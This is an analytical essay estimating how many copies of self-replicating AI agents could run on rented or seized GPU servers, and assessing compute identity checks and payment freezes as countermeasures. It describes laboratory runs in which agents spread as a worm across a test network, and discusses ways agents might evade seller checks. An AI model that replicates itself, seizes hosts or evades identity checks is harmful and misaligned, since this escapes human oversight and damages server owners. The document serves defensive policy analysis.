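In the main runs, even the five GPU machines didn't run the model. To save hardware, Guan and colleagues ran it for all 15 runs on 30 shared GPUs outside the test network. They tested separately whether the agents could install the model, giving them full access to the GPU machines from the start. The agents got the model working and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. When they only had to install the agent program, they succeeded in 30 of 32.

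Combining the two tests gives a rough estimate that, if the worm reached GPU machines as often as other machines, it would have taken over about three of the five and got the model running on about two. A headline that the worm "infected 20 machines" would then refer to about two hosts and 18 dependent machines.

The experiment also suggests that one GPU can serve roughly ten agents, since each run had the equivalent of two GPUs and ended with about 20 agents. The GPUs could handle only three to six requests at once, but they could serve more agents than that because agents spend part of their time waiting for commands to finish. This figure comes from one model and one kind of task, and the agents might have worked faster with more GPUs. It is still a measured starting point for estimating the number of copies per host, whereas the estimate in the earlier cost section was based only on memory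 sizes.

Dependent machines give agents more places to attack from, but they don't add reasoning capacity. If the agents already use all their GPU time, another hundred office computers will only make each agent wait longer. This may explain why the worm's growth was roughly linear at first, whereas a simple epidemic model would predict exponential growth. Every new agent shared the same reasoning capacity, which handled about ten requests at a time. Guan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They attribute the slow pace, about five days to reach half the network, to the hundreds of model requests that each target needed.

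Shutting down a host can also stop many agents at once. Guan and colleagues designed the worm to redirect requests when a GPU machine disappears, and they argue that no single shutdown would stop it. But in the main runs, every request passed back through a chain of machines to the first one, so disconnecting that machine would have stopped the whole population from reasoning. A real worm with several GPU hosts would be harder to stop. Defenders would still do more damage by removing a host than by removing a machine that relies on one, if they could tell the two apart.

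The runs also show why a success rate shouldn't be used as a filter for N. Only 44% of attempts to take full control of a machine succeeded, but the worm ended up with full control of 70% of the network because other agents tried again where earlier ones had failed. Multiplying the 33 machines by 44% would give about 15, but the worm controlled 23. In the population model, a low success rate mainly reduces b, the number of new copies that each copy sets up per day. About 13 machines still had no working agent after a week. Some would probably have hosted one later, while others may have been beyond this model's ability and shouldn't be counted in N.

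Conditions in the test favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one known weakness, none had active defences, and every machine could connect to all the others. If only 5% of machines in a real network were vulnerable, the network would need 660 machines to include 33 targets, and the agents would spend much of their limited reasoning on the other 627. The worm also had tools made for copying itself, which its designers added because the agents often made mistakes when they installed software on their own.

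The agents could exploit flaws that became public after their model's training had ended. Three machines had flaws disclosed in April and May 2026. With published information about these flaws, the agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An estimate of N made before a serious flaw is disclosed may therefore be too low just afterwards.

### A simulation with unlimited targets

Palisade Research also built a public simulator that uses the success rates and copying times from its experiments to project how many replicas an agent could make. The Decoder reports that, with Opus in control, the simulation produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. The simulation assumed an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the laboratory, and the researchers call the result an upper limit.

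Each replica of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two H100s, so 13,000 replicas would need 26,000. That is less than 0.2% of the GPUs Nvidia shipped in four years, but the agents would have to find them in pairs on servers they could break into. Renting 26,000 H100s would cost about $900 million a year at November prices. The middle column of the filter table has 2,250 GPUs, enough for at most 1,125 replicas. The agents would also have to copy about 119 GB of weights to each new host, or 1.5 million GB in total, and somebody would probably notice that much traffic.

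The next table applies the same initial growth rate to a limited number of hosts. It uses the population model with one copy at the start, random attempts and no removals.

| Two-GPU hosts available | Replicas after 12 hours | Replicas after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 1,125 | about 1,040 | 1,125 |
| 10,000 | about 5,700 | 10,000 |
| Unlimited | 13,000 | 169 million |

With unlimited targets, the simulated population doubles about every 53 minutes. It would need more than 15 million GPUs after about 20 hours and, by the end of the day, roughly 20 times as many as Nvidia shipped in four years. Even without any defenders, the simulated growth becomes physically impossible within a day. With 1,125 hosts, the population is close to its ceiling by the twelfth hour, and faster copying would only bring it there sooner.

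Real growth would probably be slower from the start, because the simulated agents spend no time looking for targets. If an agent needed a day to find each suitable server, copying the model in 30 minutes instead of 60 would make almost no difference. Search time is therefore more useful to measure than copying time, but no experiment described here measured it.

Criminals could also shorten the search by giving AI agents a list of vulnerable GPU servers or paying for their first machines, so the same model might start with more hosts than if it had escaped alone. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals who use AI agents than about AI systems that get out of control on their own.

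## Combining the figures into a number of copies

An income of $100 million a year would pay for about 5,700 to 11,400 hosts with one A100 each, at $17,520 to $8,760 a year per host, or about 1,400 to 2,300 of the two-H100 hosts that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs. If agents kept 30% of the money they took after deductions, they would have to take an amount equal to about 1.6% of the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 to have $100 million for computing.

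This division gives the number of hosts, not the number of copies. It also assumes that income stays the same however many copies compete for it, that nobody shuts any copies down, and that sellers have enough machines.

### Low, middle and high cases

The full estimate uses Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one 80 GB GPU. Most inputs come from the earlier estimates of cost, income and hosts.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
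|---|---|---|---|
| Income left for computing, per year | $0.27 million | $44 million | $445 million |
| Rent per host, per year | $17,000 | $17,000 | $8,760 |
| Copies per host | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Share of hosts shut down each day | 20% | 7% | 1% |
| Hosts that agents could rent | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hosts that agents could seize, before removals | 12 | 2,250 | 288,000 |

The low income is 30% of a 0.1% share of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. The other two incomes are 30% of a 0.1% share and 30% of a 1% share of estimated actual losses from online crime. The middle removal rate matches Mandiant's median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. The other removal rates and all three numbers of rentable hosts are invented. Three assumptions common to every case are also invented: a copy with no competitors earns $100 a day, each shutdown of a rented host wastes $100, and each seized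 host leads to 0.3 new ones a day while targets are plentiful.

| Running total of copies after each step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income divided by rent | 16 | 2,590 | 50,800 |
| Batching | 16 | 5,180 | 254,000 |
| Saturation | 8 | 3,970 | 242,000 |
| Removals | 4 | 3,290 | 232,000 |
| Limit on rentable hosts | 4 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Copies on seized hosts added | 8 | 5,450 | 1,442,000 |

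Batching doubles the middle total and multiplies the high one by five. The number of copies can keep rising after their combined output has stopped increasing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 GPUs running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. In its model, the rack's output stops increasing at about 870 users when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, and at about 130 users when each has 25,000.

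Saturation reduces the total by a copy's cost as a share of what it would earn without competitors, which is $100 a day here. A middle-case copy costs $23 a day, so the total falls by 23%. A low-case copy has a whole GPU to itself and costs $47 a day, so the total falls by 47%. If a copy without competitors earned only $37 a day, the lower estimate for one Fable 5 freelance attempt, low-case agents couldn't afford any rented copies.

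Removals add $7 a day to the cost of a host in the middle case, which lowers the number of copies agents can pay for by 17%. In the low case, they add $20 a day and cut the number by more than half. The limit on rentable hosts matters only when agents can pay for more copies than those hosts can hold. In the middle case, agents could pay for 3,290 copies, but the 1,000 hosts they can rent have room for only 2,000.

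Removals also reduce the number of seized hosts to 4 in the low case, 1,725 in the middle case and about 278,000 in the high case. The eight copies in the low case probably wouldn't last, because a few unlucky days could eliminate them all.

Adding the copies on seized hosts to the rented copies assumes that all copies share their income. If the 3,450 middle-case copies on seized hosts did paid work, they would push earnings down to about $26 a day per copy. A rented copy costs nearly $27 a day once removals are included, so it could no longer cover its own cost. Without sharing, the middle-case total would be about 3,450 rather than 5,450.

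The highest total is about 180,000 times the lowest, but that overstates the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If each range behind the number of copies on seized hosts is a 90% interval, and the inputs are independent and lognormally distributed, the 90% interval for those copies is roughly 100 to 50,000, instead of 4 to 1.4 million. The true interval is probably wider, since owners who leave a server exposed are also likely to secure it badly and notice intruders late.

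### Which input moves the answer most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. It treats each filter used to estimate the number of seizable hosts as a separate input.

| Input changed | Range | Total copies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of suitable GPUs that agents can reach | 0.1% to 10% | 2,350 to 36,500 |
| Share of those they can break into | 1% to 20% | 2,690 to 15,800 |
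| Copies per host | 1 to 5 | 2,730 to 13,600 |
| Share of seized hosts they can keep long enough | 20% to 80% | 3,380 to 7,520 |
| Hosts they could rent | 100 to 10,000 | 3,650 to 6,750 |
| Share of hosts shut down each day | 20% to 1% | 3,500 to 6,350 |
| Income left for computing | $0.27 million to $445 million | 3,470 to 5,450 |
| Rent per host | $17,000 to $8,760 | 5,450 throughout |

The share of GPUs that agents can reach has the largest effect on the number of copies, partly because its assumed range is so wide. Income has little effect, even though its range is wider, because sellers have a limited number of machines and seized hosts cost no rent.

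An analyst who thinks agents can't seize any GPU servers would reach a different conclusion, because the total would then include only rented copies, and the same range of incomes would move it from 20 to 2,000. It therefore makes sense to decide whether to count seized servers before refining any of the inputs.

### Why a population may never reach its ceiling

The calculation doesn't say whether a small population could grow to 5,450 copies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe one way it could fail. In their model, agents work together on each attempt to add members, and the chance of success, p(N), rises with the number of agents N. A successful attempt adds κ new agents per existing agent. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. It grows only if:

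p(N) > μ/κ

In their example, a group needs a 20% chance of success to grow, but a group of 16 agents has only a 10% chance. Each doubling in size lowers the chance of failure by about 2.4%. A group therefore needs about 463 agents to grow, and any smaller group shrinks. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

Crawley and Tanaka assume that machines and money never run short, so their population has a threshold but no upper limit. One way to add scarcity is to reduce new arrivals in proportion to the room already taken. With the numbers in their example, the population then can't grow, whatever its size, unless there is room for about 10,000 agents. So a pool that seems large enough for several thousand copies might not sustain any.

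These numbers are illustrations, and Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published cybersecurity results only for teams of up to 16 agents. Testing larger teams would show whether cooperation raises success rates enough to create such a threshold.

### Ånestrand's forecast of 100,000 copies

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) forecasts the number of escaped agents in a scenario that branches off from AI 2027, a widely read account of how AI might develop. In Ånestrand's scenario, developers build the first AI that can replicate without oversight in early 2026. A wave of escaped agents begins about six months later, after someone releases a capable open-weight model. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026 and about 1 million in early 2027.

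The calculation is in a separate "Rogue AI Count Forecast", but the scenario gives several of its assumptions. Many agents start with money from the people who deploy them. About 70% focus on earning money and spend most of it on more computing power. Another 20% work on cyberwarfare and start with state resources. Shutdowns slow growth but don't stop it, and in November the population is still below what Ånestrand calls saturation, the point where bottlenecks make further growth difficult. The population grows tenfold between November and some point from February to April, which means it doubles every four to seven weeks.

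In the middle case, each copy of Qwen3.6-27B costs $8,500 a year, so 100,000 copies would cost $850 million a year, about 19 times the middle-case income. A million copies would cost $8.5 billion a year. If fraud alone paid for the million copies and agents kept 30% of the losses, victims would have to lose about $28 billion a year, or 19% of the estimated actual losses from online crime in 2025. Income from legal work or state funding would lower that share, and using a larger model would raise the cost.

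In a reply below the post, Ånestrand wrote that copies based on Agent-2, a fictional model of roughly human ability, would be too large for the population to exceed a few million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world will have the computing power of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. If agents obtained a tenth of that and each copy needed three H100s, they could run about 3.3 million copies. Other combinations of computing share and copy size would give the same limit.

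By the start of December 2026, no self-sustaining escaped agents had been documented. An undetected population could exist, but in the forecast's scenario the public panics and governments set up teams to hunt the agents, so 100,000 copies would have been hard to miss. The November prediction therefore looks wrong. The prediction for early 2027 isn't due yet, but a single copy that escaped on 1 December would have to double about once a week to reach a million by the end of April.

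The scenario was closer to reality on capability, since by May 2026 models had copied themselves onto undefended laboratory servers. But Ånestrand's forecast also depended on agents being able to find hosts and earn money outside a laboratory, and on people being willing to release them.

In the worked estimate, 100,000 copies falls between the middle and high cases. No single change in the sensitivity table produces that many, but setting two inputs to their high values, the share of GPUs that agents can reach and the share they can break into, gives about 140,000.

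### Dividing the world's computing power by the needs of one AI

Other published counts divide the computing power available by the amount one AI needs. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, uses this method to count the first AI systems that can do any work a human professional can, and gives a range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Much of the range comes from how one AI is defined. If each AI must produce 13.33 tokens a second, one estimate of how fast a person writes, thinks and speaks, the count is at most about a ninth of what it would be if each AI only had to match human typing speed.

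In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It divided OpenAI's estimated output of 19 trillion tokens a day by the number of tokens equivalent to a day of human work. Matching the speed of human thought gives 80 million workers, while matching the tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. A different method, based on the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but it is only about 70 times smaller than 7 million.

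Two blogs reach similar totals for the whole world. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 could have done the work of at most 8 million people. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives 6.8 million digital employees for early 2026. Each works 40 hours a week, so together they equal only about 1.6 million copies running around the clock. One of the second blog's three methods starts from the industry's revenue of about $90 billion. This resembles the money ceiling, except that the income comes from paying customers.

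The same method applies to Qwen3.6-27B. If 15 million data-centre GPUs exist, 60% of them have enough memory and each of those holds two copies, there is room for 18 million copies. That is about 3,300 times the middle estimate. The difference comes from machines that agents can't reach, break into, rent or keep.

For a much larger model, Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce about 500 million tokens a second at the end of 2025, if each request had 128,000 tokens of input. That would support about 14 million copies running at 35 tokens a second each. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's supply, and Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year.

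These results are upper bounds because they assume every counted chip runs AI copies, including chips whose owners use them for something else. Each bound applies only to the model, speed and date assumed. Counts in H100 equivalents also need a memory check, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the unit by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform. Two chips with the same rating can have different amounts of memory and so hold different numbers of copies.

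A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argued that an escaped system might try to run on most of the world's computing power, so counting only the chips that trained it would underestimate the number of copies. They also argued that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid other customers for cloud servers until such systems filled the world's chips. If escaped agents could do the same, the upper bound would be close to the expected number of copies. But they would have to earn more per chip than every other user, including anyone running the same open-weight model without having to hide from investigators.

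### Mistakes to look for in a finished estimate

An analyst who receives someone else's number can often find the error without redoing the whole calculation.

| Mistake | How it shows | Effect on the middle case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting copies as hosts | Every copy pays for a whole server, or the number of copies per host is missing | 5,450 copies seem to need 5,450 GPUs instead of 2,725 |
| Treating losses as income | Income is a reported loss multiplied by a percentage, with no deductions | Income is $148 million instead of $44 million |
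| Assuming unlimited targets | Growth never slows, or the total needs more GPUs than exist | The total has no ceiling |
| Adding ceilings that constrain each other | The total includes both the copies agents could pay for and the copies sellers could host | 5,290 rented copies instead of 2,000 |
| Reading a ceiling as a prediction | The total has a date but no starting population or growth rate | "5,450 copies by June" |

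Some of these mistakes can partly cancel out. An analyst who treats losses as income but allows only one copy per host raises the middle-case income about 3.4 times and halves the number of copies it buys. The total may look reasonable despite both errors, so the units at each step still need checking.

Two correct counts of the same population can also differ if they are based on different definitions. Crawley and Tanaka count a controlling agent and its internal subagents as one unit when these act as one system. Counting every running copy separately would give a higher number.

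### Why the number of copies says little about harm

Two models can need the same hardware but differ greatly in how well they copy themselves. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while Qwen3.6-27B did so in a third of its runs. An estimate based only on rental cost and memory could give similar maximum numbers of copies for both, even though Qwen3.5-35B-A3B might be unable to spread at all.

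*Counting AGIs* corrects for ability with a factor called capabilities per token. A value of 0.1 means that the AI needs ten times as many tokens as a person for the same work, so the paper's tables divide the population by ten. The printed formula puts the factor in the denominator, which would multiply the population by ten. The tables are the better guide for anyone reusing the method.

The harm also depends on the agents' goals. In Ånestrand's scenario, only 3,000 of the 100,000 escaped instances (3%) have destructive goals, and 70,000 are trying to earn money. The 3,000 could do more damage than the 70,000, or less if they were poor at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

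The total number of copies is more useful if it is given with the model, its speed and its success rate on a relevant task. The middle case would then be 5,450 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, each writing at most about 27 tokens a second. This model copied itself in a third of laboratory runs against an undefended server.

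## Judging whether identity checks on compute buyers work like vaccination

In the middle estimate, 2,000 of the 5,450 copies run on servers that agents rent. Sellers could turn those agents away if they could identify them. Banks already have to identify their customers under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and compute KYC would place a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power. It would not affect the other 3,450 copies, because they run on machines that were seized rather than rented.

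The vaccination threshold, 1 - 1/R0, would apply to identity checks only if each refusal used up an attempt that might have succeeded elsewhere. If a refused agent went to another seller instead, checks would only reduce the number of hosts it could rent.

### What a seller would have to check

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on the rules for banks. A seller of computing power would record a corporate customer's legal form, proof of incorporation and directors, and identify anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The seller would compare these details with government registers, ask what the computing power was for, and watch for usage that didn't fit the answer. It would also report high-risk customers to the government, possibly including those whose funding had no clear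 source.

Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with the training of dangerous models and access by foreign militaries, but in a footnote they also consider an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, for instance to copy itself. They write that sellers should make sure their customers are "legitimate legal entities". An agent is not a legal entity, so a seller that checked competently would refuse one that applied under its own name.

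In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would apply to rented machines on which customers can run software of their choice. Every US seller and reseller would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, internet addresses and means of payment, then verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people behind them. Sellers could use any method that gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was.

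Sellers would keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account. Once a year, they would tell the department how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. That figure would help an analyst, but it would leave out false identities that sellers had accepted.

The rule wouldn't cover the whole market. US customers would have to give their details, but sellers wouldn't have to verify them. Foreign subsidiaries of US companies would be exempt, and other sellers could apply for an exemption if they followed approved security practices. The rule probably wouldn't apply to companies that sell only the output of their own models, because their customers can't install software.

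### Where the measures stand in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024. The proposal rests on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, which covers identity checks, in January 2021. The second, which President Biden signed in 2023, added reports on AI training and checks by foreign resellers. Trump revoked it in January 2025. A proposed rule is not binding, so an analyst should put its coverage at zero unless a final version has been published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

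A different measure before Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would let the Commerce Department control foreign persons' use of restricted US technology over a network, as it already controls exports. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate's banking committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in August. A Senate version, which David McCormick introduced in December 2025, went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. Either bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when the current term ends in early January 2027.

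The House text does not require identity checks. However, its definition of remote access includes access that results from negligence, which would give sellers a reason to find out who their customers are. Before acting, the department would have to decide that a particular use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

In 2023, Egan and Heim reviewed the positions of the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. None of the measures they describe required sellers to identify people who rent computing power. That review is three years old, so an analyst should check each country's current law before counting its sellers as covered.

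Some sellers check customers without being legally required to. Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that they normally ask for an email address and a payment method, but that the industry has no standard set of questions. Estimating current coverage therefore requires surveying what sellers do.

### Why training thresholds leave out a copy's server

Egan and Heim wanted detailed checks only for customers who used about as much computation as training a leading 2023 model such as GPT-4 required. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Renting a server with eight H200s costs about $323,000 a year at the November prices used earlier, so a customer who rented one would take about 155 years to spend $50 million. The 1,000 rented hosts in the middle estimate cost $17 million a year in total, so even if agents rented them all through a single account, they would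 take about three years to reach the threshold.

These figures are approximate, because a dollar buys more computation now than in 2023. But even if they are off by a factor of ten, the single server would still take 15 years to reach the threshold. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more, and escaped agents would be among those using far less. The paper also does not cover inference, which is the only kind of computing a copy needs.

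| Measure | Identity check | Size threshold | Covers the rental of one to eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's detailed checks | Yes | Computation to train a leading model | No |
| Commerce proposal, customer checks | Foreign customers only | None | Yes, for foreign customers |
| Commerce proposal, training reports | Seller names the foreign customer | Large models that meet set technical conditions | No |
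| Remote Access Security Act | None in the bill | None | Only if later regulations did so |

The Commerce proposal's customer checks come closest to what would be needed against escaped agents, because they have no minimum size and cover free trials. Egan and Heim also suggest combining the two plans, with light checks for every customer and detailed ones above the training threshold. Only the light checks matter for estimating the number of escaped agents.

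### What share of rentable hosts a rule would cover

A 2026 online discussion of escaped agents included a count of GPU offers by country on one large marketplace. Of the first 1,024 offers, 439 were in the United States and 15 in Puerto Rico. Canada had 102, China 58, and the Czech Republic and Germany 48 each. The rest were in 19 other countries and territories, ranging from 34 in Sweden to one in Italy.

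The next table uses these shares to estimate coverage if each group of countries made sellers check every customer. It assumes that checks never fail, that agents find every seller that doesn't check, and that the 1,000 rentable hosts in the middle estimate are distributed like the offers.

| Where checks apply | Share of offers covered | Rented copies left | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 2,000 | 5,450 |
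| United States, including Puerto Rico | 44% | 1,110 | 4,560 |
| The above and the European Union | 69% | 630 | 4,080 |
| The above and Canada | 79% | 430 | 3,880 |
| The above and the UK, Japan, South Korea, Norway and Iceland | 89% | 210 | 3,660 |

Coverage of about 80% would therefore require the United States, Canada and all the EU countries to agree. That coverage would remove nearly four-fifths of the rented copies but less than a third of the total, because most copies run on seized hosts. An analyst who thinks agents can't seize GPU servers would expect the total to fall from 2,000 to 430.

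The count is a weak guide to the whole market because it comes from one marketplace and stops at 1,024 offers. It also counts one gaming card and a server with eight data-centre GPUs as one offer each. The largest cloud companies don't sell through such marketplaces and have a much larger share of the world's GPUs, so a US rule might cover more hosts than the table suggests.

A machine's location also doesn't determine which law applies to its seller. The Commerce proposal would cover any US company that rents out machines, wherever the machines are. The rule could apply to a US marketplace's foreign customers even when the machine is in Europe or Asia, but a rental from the marketplace's foreign subsidiary could be exempt.

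### What a refused buyer does next

In the earlier population model, each copy attempts 0.3 new copies a day and lasts ten days on average. Suppose all 2,000 hosts are for rent, and checks cover 80% of them and never fail.

If copies contact hosts at random, the reproduction number falls from 3 to 0.6, and a small population halves about every 17 days until it disappears. If they instead search for sellers without checks, they fill the 400 hosts there after about a month, and the population stays at 400.

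Renting would probably resemble directed search even if agents didn't know which sellers check their customers. When 80% of hosts are behind checks, a buyer who picks hosts at random needs five tries on average to find one without them. If each application takes an hour, the search takes five hours, which is short compared with the ten days a copy lasts. In the random-contact model, a refused copy waits more than three days before trying again. That delay makes sense if the copy is saving up for rent, but a refusal doesn't use up its savings.

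For checks to work more like vaccination, a refusal would have to leave the agent worse off, for instance by losing it the account it applied with or by alerting other sellers to the attempt. Egan and Heim recommend that sellers share information about suspicious customers, although US competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell each other. They point to a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the other names.

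People in online discussions disagree about how much identity checks could achieve. One argued that stopping agents from committing crimes for money would be hard, but stopping them from paying for computing power would be relatively easy. Others replied that this would mean controlling every rental of an eight-GPU server, and that many places sold GPUs and asked few questions. One of them had just rented three such servers without any identity check. Their 24 GPUs could hold 48 copies of Qwen3.6-27B.

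The two sides partly agree. One participant thought agents would always find some GPUs, but also that the world could shut them out of most of the supply. In the example with 80% coverage, agents lose 1,600 hosts and keep 400, which fits both views. Whether that counts as stopping them depends on how much harm 400 copies could do.

Participants in a later discussion disagreed about whether sellers without identity checks would stay in business. One expected large marketplaces to tighten their rules once criminals used them on a large scale, and rich countries to pressure other countries. Another replied that some owners outside US jurisdiction would keep selling access for cryptocurrency. If the first participant is right, coverage of identity checks would rise as agents caused more trouble, and a population of agents that caused little trouble would keep more of its hosts than a destructive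 one.

Honest customers might move as well. Some companies warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that the threat of restrictions on foreign users would send business to foreign sellers. Egan and Heim expect the same of customers who value privacy highly, if the United States acts alone. If a tenth of the covered supply of machines moved to sellers without checks to serve these customers, coverage would fall from 80% to 72%, and escaped agents could compete for those machines too. This is the main reason for several countries to adopt checks together.

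### How often the checks would fail

No identity check catches every false customer, so the protection is leaky. The next table keeps coverage at 80% and varies the share of attempts that the checks stop. With directed search, copies take the 400 unchecked hosts first, then use their remaining attempts on sellers that check.

| Attempts that checks stop | Ceiling with random contact | Ceiling with directed search |
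|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 400 |
| 90% | 0 | about 510 |
| 80% | about 85 | 800 |
| 50% | about 840 | nearly 2,000 |

With random contact, the population dies out if checks stop more than 83% of attempts. With directed search, better checks lower the ceiling towards 400 copies but never below it. Once checks stop 90% of attempts, perfecting them would remove at most about 110 more copies, while extending checks of the same quality to half of the unchecked hosts would remove about 250. An analyst should therefore look at coverage before the quality of the best sellers' checks.

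The table treats each host as a separate attempt, but sellers check accounts, and one account may rent many servers. Suppose a seller refuses 95% of false applications but lets each accepted customer rent 50 servers. Each false application then yields 2.5 servers on average. If new customers could rent only one server until they had built up a record, the average would be 0.05. Limiting how many servers a new account can rent can therefore matter more than a stricter check.

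The Bureau of Industry and Security also asked whether customers should be able to use an account while the seller is still verifying them. A copy can install itself in an hour or less, so it could start running before the check is finished. But if sellers close unverified accounts within three days, a copy that sets up 0.3 others a day would average at most 0.9 before losing its host, which is too few to replace it.

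#### What tests of AI agents show

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a set of tests called RepliBench in April 2025. The tests cover separate skills an AI system would need to copy itself, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did better on obtaining money and computing power than on installing themselves and keeping access. These results stop at models from October 2025, and Air and colleagues' tests in 2026 suggest that installation has become much easier since then.

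The 60% is an average over tasks as different as obtaining model weights and staying on a machine, so it doesn't measure the chance of passing an identity check. The Institute also says the tests simplify what an agent would face in practice. An agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time, although it might be able to retry a failed step.

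The results still weaken one argument for the checks, that AI agents would be too clumsy to deal with them. The UK AI Security Institute found no sign that models tried to copy themselves without being told to, so its figures show what models can do rather than what they are likely to do.

#### What banks' experience shows

Egan and Heim draw several lessons from the US rules under which banks have checked their customers for decades. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry. A law that requires checks is therefore poor evidence that they are widespread until regulators have penalised somebody for ignoring it.

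Banks had to report transactions above $10,000, so some customers deliberately kept theirs below that amount, a practice Congress later made a crime. Compute buyers could do the same if the rules had a published size threshold. A rule with no minimum size would avoid this problem but apply to many more customers.

Identity checks at banks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial companies spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. Even so, the US Treasury has had trouble with criminals who hide behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, so it wrote a rule that would require companies to report who controls them.

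None of these figures gives the share of determined criminals that banks turn away, which an analyst needs for the table above. Spending measures effort, and reports count only the customers that a bank found suspicious. Sellers of computing power could get a better figure by hiring testers to submit applications that staff should refuse, then counting how many the staff accept. This would also test the claim, which some companies made to the Bureau of Industry and Security, that the checks would be ineffective because malicious users are skilled enough to avoid them.

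Identity checks can also help after an attacker gets past them. The Commerce proposal was partly a response to attackers who quickly replace one rented server with another. If sellers keep payment details and internet addresses, investigators who find one bad account can look for others that match. This is more like contact tracing than vaccination, and in the population model it raises the removal rate. It does little about hosts rented from sellers that keep no records.

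### Checks on payments

A seller that takes bank cards benefits from the bank's check on the cardholder. Egan and Heim note that customers who spend tens of millions of dollars usually negotiate with a sales team, which may already do something like an identity check to make sure the company gets paid. Someone who rents a single GPU for a few dollars an hour gets no such attention. If the seller accepts cryptocurrency from that customer without verifying their identity, neither the seller nor a bank has checked who is paying.

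Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can still freeze an escaped agent's cryptocurrency, but only if they know which funds belong to it. They may learn this from a fraud victim's complaint or from a seller's records. Money the agent earned honestly would be harder to freeze than stolen money, because there would be no victim to report it.

Freezing funds lowers the number of copies agents can pay for without changing the number of hosts on the market. In the middle estimate, agents could pay for 3,290 rented copies, but sellers have room for only 2,000. If officials and companies froze up to 29% of every copy's earnings, the number of rented copies would stay at 2,000. Freezing half would lower that number to about 1,040. Above 73%, no rented copy could cover its costs, because even a copy without competitors would keep less than the $27 a day it costs to run.

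Payment checks and identity checks partly duplicate each other. If identity checks had already cut the rentable hosts to 200, with room for 400 copies, freezing half of the agents' earnings would not reduce the number of copies further, because the agents could still pay for 1,040. Subtracting the effect of each measure separately would therefore overstate their combined effect.

Freezing an agent's funds would have one advantage over refusing to rent to it, because the agent couldn't spend those funds at any seller, including those that don't check identities. If a seller only refuses, the agent can take its money elsewhere, perhaps offering a higher price.

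### Costs to privacy and to small customers

Privacy objections depend on what a seller has to look at. Egan and Heim argue that their scheme would not require access to a customer's code or data, because sellers already count chip-hours for billing. Some cloud services use hardware that prevents the seller from seeing what a customer runs. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents the seller from telling an escaped agent from an ordinary customer by its work. The check would have to rely on identity, payment and rough patterns of use.

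The records create a privacy risk, because thousands of sellers could end up holding names, addresses and payment details valuable to thieves. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to such concerns by limiting access to staff who need the records and by leaving out national identification numbers, which it judged unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. Sellers would also need a procedure for honest customers who fail a check or whose identity someone else has used.

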